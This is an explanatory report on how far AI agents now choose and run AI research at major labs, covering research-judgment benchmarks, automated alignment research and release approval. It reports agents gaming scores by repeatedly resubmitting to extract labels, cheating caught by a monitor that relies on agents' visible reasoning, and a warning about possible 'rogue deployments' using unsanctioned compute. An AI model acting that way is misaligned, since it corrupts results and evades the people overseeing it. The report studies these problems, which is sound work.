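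But waiting time is a poor measure of how much people decide. If the person who has to answer is away, an agent asking permission to delete a temporary file waits just as long as one asking which of two hypotheses to test. Anthropic could let agents delete their own temporary files and cut a lot of waiting without giving up any say over research direction. People could also give up that say without reducing the waiting, by approving every request unread.

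As agents take over implementation, people spend more of the day choosing what the agents should do. Setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring, Business Today reports. Engineers described becoming leaders and managers of agents, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Inc. Russia reports that technical staff now spend 16% more time in meetings, and that employees see the strategic part of their work growing from a fifth of the job to 90%. The 90% is the employees' impression, which Anthropic did not measure, but it fits the other changes.

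People who direct agents may also know less about the options they are choosing between. By the study's estimate, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. One of Owen's participants thought people learn what decisions a project involves by writing the code themselves, and directing agents leaves little time for that. A person who directs a dozen agents from their summaries makes more decisions than before, and the agents influence each decision through what they include in the summaries.

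Hiring has shifted in the same direction. Managers now look for autonomy and judgment more than particular technical skills, and junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, as NDTV reports. The company tripled in size within a year, so the 14% is a share of a much larger staff. Still, junior engineers traditionally learned to set an agenda by starting with small tasks, and it is unclear how people will learn this if agents do those tasks.

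### Computing power under agents' control at Google

Google DeepMind described its own use of agents in the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model this autumn. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main results. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. People edited the rest, and a person checks every change before release. People also remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. DeepMind based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who are well placed to know who sets the agenda but probably know less about how a junior researcher picks the next experiment.

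A few weeks later DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that agents now directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). He said that the agents use it to run experiments autonomously and that their share will grow. In some parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. Google intends to keep human oversight of the process because of the risk of losing control, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

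If the German account is accurate, it bears more directly on who sets research direction than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's percentages. An agent with its own computing budget can choose experiments within that budget without asking anyone. This can be consistent with the safety report, because people can choose the overall direction and still give agents some chips to explore it with. How much it matters depends on how large the agents' share is and what they may do with it, and GoogleWatchBlog reports neither. Agents with 1% of the chips could run many small trials whose results people would then judge, while agents with 40% would be setting a large part of the research agenda.

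A budget also limits only agents that keep to it. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered February and March, METR judged that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission (quoted in Pistillo and colleagues). Such agents would decide how to use computing power that nobody had given them. Company figures on delegated work could easily leave this out, because they are based on the tasks people hand over.

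The three companies' figures cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. OpenAI publishes how often agents finish a task, Google how many code changes agents handle alone, and Anthropic the share of work that Claude leads. A company could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The figures also cannot be assumed to hold for Meta, xAI or the large Chinese developers, which may divide the work quite differently. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies disclose this kind of information voluntarily and sporadically, and that the reports they publish with a new model describe the model but not how the company organized the research behind it.

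## How well AI chooses the next experiment

OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at picking promising directions, while Google already lets agents use some of its computing power on experiments they choose themselves. Both positions depend on how well agents can tell which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, a skill called research judgment or, often, research taste. Researchers usually test this skill by giving a model and an expert the same project at the same point, letting each choose what to do next, and scoring the choices.

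An AI's choice of experiment is hard to score because a team normally learns only how the option it pursued turned out. A tester can ask someone who has seen how the project ended to grade the choice, ask experts which of two options they prefer, or carry out both and compare the results.

### Anthropic's comparison of next steps

Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher's choice of next step took the work off course for a while. It showed several Claude models only the work before that choice and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then graded whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Across 129 such moments, the grader preferred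 the step proposed by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%.

This test does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose a sound next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the moments when the first one chose badly, the second will have chosen well in 70% of them and will look far better. A score of 64% on someone else's mistakes is therefore compatible with being better than that person, equally good, or considerably worse.

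Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. In a footnote, it reports that on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, the grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's choices were detours and the rest were strong moves, the grader would prefer the suggestions of a model with these scores about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). For that figure to reach half, about 68% of the researcher's choices would have to be detours. Real choices don't all fall into these two groups, and Anthropic does not say how common detours are, but it seems unlikely that its researchers go wrong that often.

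Hindsight probably distorts both figures. The grader knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly, while the model's alternative was untested and could still look promising, so the true figure may be lower than 64%. With the strong moves, the grader knew that the researcher's step had worked, so the true figure may be higher than 20%. The second set still shows that the grader did not prefer Claude's suggestions regardless of their quality.

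Every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so the improvement between models is more informative than either score alone. The 13-point rise amounts to about 17 moments. Each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Predicting which idea will work

Published results can be used to score judgment without a grader's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which idea had done better on most of the original paper's benchmarks.

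Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing earlier papers. It correctly predicted the result for 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as guessing.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts on each pair got 22 right (48.9%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing expert on each topic, the experts' score rose to 27 (60%). The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each short description, which is very different from choosing the next step in a project they have worked on for months. The comparison shows that experts find such predictions difficult, but it is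 too small to show that the system has better judgment than a good researcher.

Later work has overtaken parts of this result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% on pairs of ideas, where each pair concerned one benchmark. GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same test without extra training. The questions differ from those in the earlier test, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it no longer seems safe to say that general-purpose models can only guess.

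Many questions in safety research have no benchmark that could settle them, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' just 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

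On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' rates were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to.

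The benchmark measures agreement with a small group of researchers, who may share the same mistaken preferences. It also keeps only cases where people tend to agree, which inflates the human score. Still, the results are a reason not to treat judgment as a single skill. Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on these proposals, but about as well as experts when it could run experiments and learn from them.

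### TasteVal

That second result comes from the most direct test so far, in which models and experts carry out the experiments they choose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight tasks drawn from AI R&D, including selecting training data, adapting existing models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that solutions cannot end up in training data, but they published one task they did not use.

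In that example, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection and measures its average error on clean text, counting every language equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu pages, how strictly to filter out junk, and which of these questions to investigate first.

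Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents to separate judgment from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment and interprets the resulting report. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code but may not suggest experiments or draw conclusions. A monitoring model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. The Researcher sees a score on practice data after each experiment, but the final result comes from hidden test data.

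The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Models' scores are averages over six attempts at each task, so a model that equals the baseline matches, on average, the best of about three experts rather than a typical one.

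The main measure, the compute multiplier, is a ratio of computing times:

**compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score ÷ model's hours to reach the same score**

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach a certain score divided by the time the model takes to reach it. That score is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores time and compares final results. It is the model's improvement over a deliberately weak solution, divided by the expert's improvement over the same solution.

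| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
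| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to match them, but its final results were only modestly better than theirs. Each attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and Astra include 1, so those models could be somewhat worse than the experts.

Models are quickly becoming more efficient at reaching a given result, but the results themselves are improving much more slowly. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two can differ this much because improvement on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in time.

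The transcripts show some remaining weaknesses in Fable 5.1. It rarely repeated an experiment, so on the mathematics team it might adopt a recipe because of a half-point gain that was only noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, which made it less likely to abandon a bad idea partway through.

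Original ideas played almost no part in the results. Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, and 72% of those combined existing methods. Skillfully combining existing methods seems to work well within forty hours on one chip, so these results leave open whether people are better at the rarer discoveries that change a field.

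Models also did worse when they had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice data in modified versions of four tasks. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

The ordinary tasks are unusually easy to run experiments on. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and every experiment runs on one chip. Large developers run many experiments in parallel at far greater scale, and the match with experts may not hold under those conditions. TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn have already decided what the Researcher should improve and how to measure it.

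### Choosing from a list and forming an agenda

An agent that always picks the best option on a list will still miss a better idea that the list leaves out. For example, the lead of the mathematics team could ask an agent to choose between more worked solutions, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. An agent guessing at random would pick the best of the three a third of the time. But one of her colleagues suspects that the model mostly makes arithmetic mistakes, so the best remedy may be to give it a calculator, which isn't one of the three options.

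Without a list, the agent has to examine the model's wrong answers, suspect that arithmetic is the problem, and think of an experiment to separate arithmetic mistakes from faulty reasoning. TasteVal tests this kind of work with a fixed target, and the best models do it well.

An agent setting the research agenda has no such target. It would have to compare a better mathematics score with better coding or more thorough safety testing, and these have no common measure. The best choice depends partly on what the company wants to achieve, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

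*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes predicting how an idea will turn out from choosing a direction within a particular project. This matters for interpreting forecasting tests such as Wen and colleagues', because an agent could correctly predict that reinforcement learning will beat worked solutions and still recommend it to a team that has neither the chips nor the time.

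*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research that models propose without a list of options with the papers that researchers later released. A proposal that matches no later paper may still be good, since researchers do not pursue every good idea. But experts who did not know which ideas came from AI judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models had not anticipated. The comparison probably favors people somewhat, because a released paper describes an idea that someone managed to carry out. It still suggests that harmless differences in preference do not fully explain why models' proposals differ from researchers' choices.

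### Whether research judgment can be trained

Anthropic described both sides of this dispute in June. More computing power and data might never give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case AI would need a new kind of architecture. Or AI might fail at judgment for a while and then succeed, as it did with explaining jokes. The analogy with jokes is weak evidence, and less informative than training experiments, because models that learned one elusive skill won't necessarily learn another.

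GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from chance to 77% after it saw the outcomes of a few thousand past comparisons. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge model on citations, and the model also worked on papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) used records of what institutions had selected, in fields where experiments often cannot settle which idea is better. So models can learn to predict which research will succeed, attract citations or be selected. However, citations and selection depend on fashion as well as merit, and an agent trained on them might direct research toward topics that are already crowded.

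These systems also tend to be more accurate when they give a verdict without reasons. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when trained on outcomes alone, but about 48% when also trained on its own written reasoning. Mule and colleagues narrowed the gap, with 71.35% for a model that explains its answers and 77.1% for one that only answers. If the mathematics team used the more accurate kind, it would get a recommendation without an argument that anyone could check.

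The strongest argument that judgment will remain a human advantage is that research agendas provide little feedback to train on. There are far fewer examples of agendas than of experiment choices, their results arrive late, and luck influences those results more. Someone training an agent to choose experiments can collect thousands of choices whose results arrive within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the largest developers may not yet be training directly for this skill, so there may be easy gains left.

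Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether AI's skill at choosing problems improves as fast as its skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend, restated in terms of general capability, into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development. The estimated chance that better research judgment alone could make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. Their extrapolation, which they call naive, assumes that the two skills improve equally fast, but nobody has measured whether they do.

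Anthropic argues that progress might not depend much on how well AI chooses experiments, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. TasteVal's results fit that view, since neither the experts nor the models needed to invent anything. But incremental fixes are still wasted if the problem was badly chosen.

The best models match or beat strong experts at choosing experiments toward a measurable goal at small scale, so it is already hard to argue that humans have a lasting advantage in this kind of choice. People plausibly still have an advantage in setting research agendas, but the evidence is thin, partly because a proper test would be expensive. A company would have to fund both an agent's plan for the next quarter and the chief scientist's plan to find out which was better.

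## What happens when agents run a whole research project

An agent that runs a whole research project has to choose good experiments and decide when an idea has failed, when the evidence is strong enough, and when to stop. These decisions are much easier if the project has an automatic score. When the mathematics team asks an agent to reach 80% on its test, the agent can run the test after every attempt and see whether it is getting closer. If the team instead asks whether the model understands the mathematics or has only memorized methods, the agent has to decide what would count as an answer, and no program can check whether it has found one.

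In the summer of 2026, separate groups of researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 projects with and without a score to improve. Its methods beat proposals from experienced safety researchers when there was a score, but experts rejected both papers it wrote when there wasn't. Because the model was the same, its general ability can't explain the difference in results, but the projects differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment.

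### A problem with a single score

The Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment, published in April, used the simplest arrangement. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, nine copies of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a problem that researchers call weak-to-strong supervision. A weaker AI model teaches a stronger one by labeling its training examples, and some of the labels are wrong. The challenge is to get the stronger model to do better than its teacher, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that the student recovers:

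**performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)**

The best possible score is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and achieved a best result of 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

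People chose the problem and the score, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents came up with the hypotheses and decided what to try next. Without these starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Requiring agents to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, writing a plan and then writing code also made the results worse.

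The best method carried over to new data fairly well, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods in the real training process for Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic concludes that such agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with.

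Some agents also improved the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, so people played an important part in reviewing the work as well as setting it up.

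### Ten safety failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten known problems with AI behavior, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The problems include deception, power seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and all ten already had public benchmarks. The agents had to retrain small open models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, to behave better.

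For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranked a few possible methods, and wrote a short paper describing its choice before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The research agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the result went on the leaderboard. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

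Chen and colleagues again scored each benchmark by the share of a gap that was closed, this time the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 53%. The geometric mean stopped agents from doing well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

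According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every case in Petri, an audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

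These results generalized much better than April's, probably partly because of the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Here, agents found the methods, but people chose the goals, validated the benchmarks and required agents to improve several at once. If people had chosen a single benchmark, the same agents could have developed methods that were useful only on that benchmark.

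The published paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" matters because agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The safeguard against damaging the model's other abilities covered only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and it rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be noise.

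Another test more closely resembled how companies build models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, and only for the ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to address many more, so the test does not show that an agent could replace that training.

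Cheating continued on a smaller scale. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and no reported method depended on cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The monitor was itself Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may do less.

### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is uneven

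Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers never saw a score, though, because the team running the study implemented and tested each researcher's method only once its description was final. The agents could learn from every failure, and Chen and colleagues reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

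In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. The agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the proposals of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. In TasteVal, where the experts could also learn from their experiments, Opus 4.8 only roughly matched the best expert's results. Much of its lead over the 28 researchers may therefore have come from being able to try again.

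The study also tested whether agents benefit from a human research direction. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty let the agents choose, and the results were similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But each of these runs began with a survey of published work, and when the agents chose their own direction, they mostly chose one that people had already explored. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

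Anthropic suggested in April that a large number of ideas might make up for poor research judgment. That is plausible when a trial takes half an hour and a program scores it, since an agent can try 149 bad ideas for each good one. It is less plausible for failures that appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and having many ideas helps little with a question that has no score.

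### Two questions without a score

It is hard to test agents on such questions because somebody has to judge the answers. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, and a few were accepted. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half the accepted papers.

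In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked the papers' authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

One question was whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing the model's parameters. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate as the patients change, without anyone noticing, because the correct answers arrive late. The agent had to use features specific to this kind of model to design an alarm that would sound when accuracy fell, but not every time the data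 looked different.

Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and web access. It could start other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice about the research.

Both papers failed, with the personality paper scoring 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering went much better than expected. The agents repaired broken computing jobs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed in advance had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

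### From six ideas to a negative result

The agent working on the alarm began with six ideas for detecting trouble from the model's internal workings. It rejected the last of them 14 hours into the project, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests were weak because it took real tables and changed the data artificially, using data that had changed in the real world only for some final checks.

The agent then changed what it was trying to show, arguing for the rest of the project that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for building such an alarm. A researcher might instead have tested the most promising idea on better data or started again with a different approach.

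The agent then sent its draft through ten rounds of AI review, all of which ended in a "Weak Reject". The AI reviewers identified the main weakness. In its final review of its own work, the agent warned that the failure of six hand-designed measurements did not show that every possible measurement would fail. Viet Nguyen, the human reviewer, made the same criticism and called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had responded to such criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, without running the experiments that might have answered it. It also gave too much weight to its most lenient AI reviewer.

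The agent stopped with 3.5 hours left, received the extra day, and then submitted with about 59% of its model budget, roughly $1,770, unspent. Its paper also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on the artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where 0.5 equals chance. Nguyen thought it largely repeated earlier work.

The other agent made a similar mistake. It planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, got a basic positive result from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents were good at proposing ideas, which fits the results of tests that score a single choice of experiment. But they were bad at judging how much evidence they needed before dropping an idea or settling on one.

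However, the agents reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments in the final papers, and Nguyen praised how thoroughly the paper documented its limitations. He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested do not work. The agent reported its failed experiments correctly but drew much too broad a conclusion from them.

### How far the rejections generalize

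Two papers are a very small sample, and both questions came from work aimed at a top conference. Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early and note that the same failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and a later repeat with another model. This makes the failures less likely to be due to chance, but the five runs covered only two questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, gave some sign of this when he remarked that it missed the point of his team's paper, though he noted that he would leave this comment out of a formal review. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both papers were clearly poor, and they have released the reviews so that other experts can judge. Regardless of the reviewers' preferences, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit,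 which alone would have disqualified them, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance.

The organizers may also have been biased. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. They recruited collaborators with other views and want people who disagree with them to help run future evaluations.

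Another possible cause of the failures is the software around the model, which affects how an agent remembers instructions and keeps track of its budget. That software, OpenClaw, had a bug that forced 14 restarts in the alarm project and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers were about equally bad. They also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This agent found data that had changed in the real world, which was a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, began testing its solution at scale only when most of the money was gone, and again produced nothing new.

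The instructions may also have encouraged the negative-results paper, because the agents had to write a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. More time would probably not have saved it, since the agent left much of its budget unused.

The rejections are good evidence of what leading models could do in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because newer models could well do better. Opus 5.5 has since done much better than Opus 4.8 at choosing experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in advanced AI research, but they plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers and with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

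Kirgis and colleagues also concede that they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended questions. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents could contribute a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper. Someone would still have to choose what to scale up and decide whether a fix had worked.

### Errors in research that is hard to check

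The reviewers in the shadow evaluations had already worked out an answer, an advantage that a company usually lacks. If the mathematics team gives an agent a question nobody has studied, no one will have spent months learning which conclusions are too broad.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for research on whether AI systems are safe. It calls a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, and "fuzzy" if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. One of the paper's examples of these harder tasks is deciding which research directions deserve resources.

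They give several reasons why agents' errors on such tasks might be harder to notice than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that judges miss. Agents can also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may rush.

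Studies that each look sound can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a model is dangerous only if all three are. The risk is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if all three rely on the same doubtful assumption and so are wrong together. Copies of one model are particularly likely to share assumptions because they have the same training and tendencies. A company could therefore treat a hundred agreeing studies by such copies as strong evidence when they provide little more evidence than one study would.

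This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. That was true in the shadow evaluations, where the agents' mistakes were obvious to experts and the agents had listed most of them in their own reviews. People also make errors that go unnoticed for years, and in most fields later work eventually corrects them. But a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

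It therefore matters a lot who sets the score. In both Anthropic projects, people chose it and could compare it with what they cared about. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose their own measures of safety and new research directions, while people evaluate the results much as a funder evaluates the work it funds. If an agent's measure had a subtle flaw, every later project that optimized it would have the same flaw, and the scores would keep rising.

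## Who approves training runs, releases and risk assessments

The invented company has used the mathematics team's recipe in a full-size model, and a senior officer must now decide whether to release it. Most of the results look good, but one safety test was inconclusive. The officer did not build the tests, and she has time to read perhaps thirty pages about a model that held 10,000 test conversations. Her knowledge of the model therefore depends on what other people, and increasingly agents, chose to include in those pages.

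Companies publish rules on who approves training runs, releases and risk assessments, but it is harder to find out how much those people still decide themselves.

### Who signs

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains what harm its models could do, which safeguards it uses, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

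The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or deploy models.

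The two officers normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making the decision. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic considers the overall danger from AI high but relies heavily on the argument that its own models add relatively little, given what competitors' models can already do.

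Approving a Risk Report is different from approving a release. A report covers every model that is publicly available on a given date, plus some that only employees can use, and new releases do not have to wait for the next report. The August 2026 report came out on the 14th and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). It covered the period up to July 15, according to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), so Anthropic used the full 30 days that its policy allows between that date and publication. Individual releases fall under the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Large training runs presumably do too, since Anthropic does not specify a size above which a run needs separate approval.

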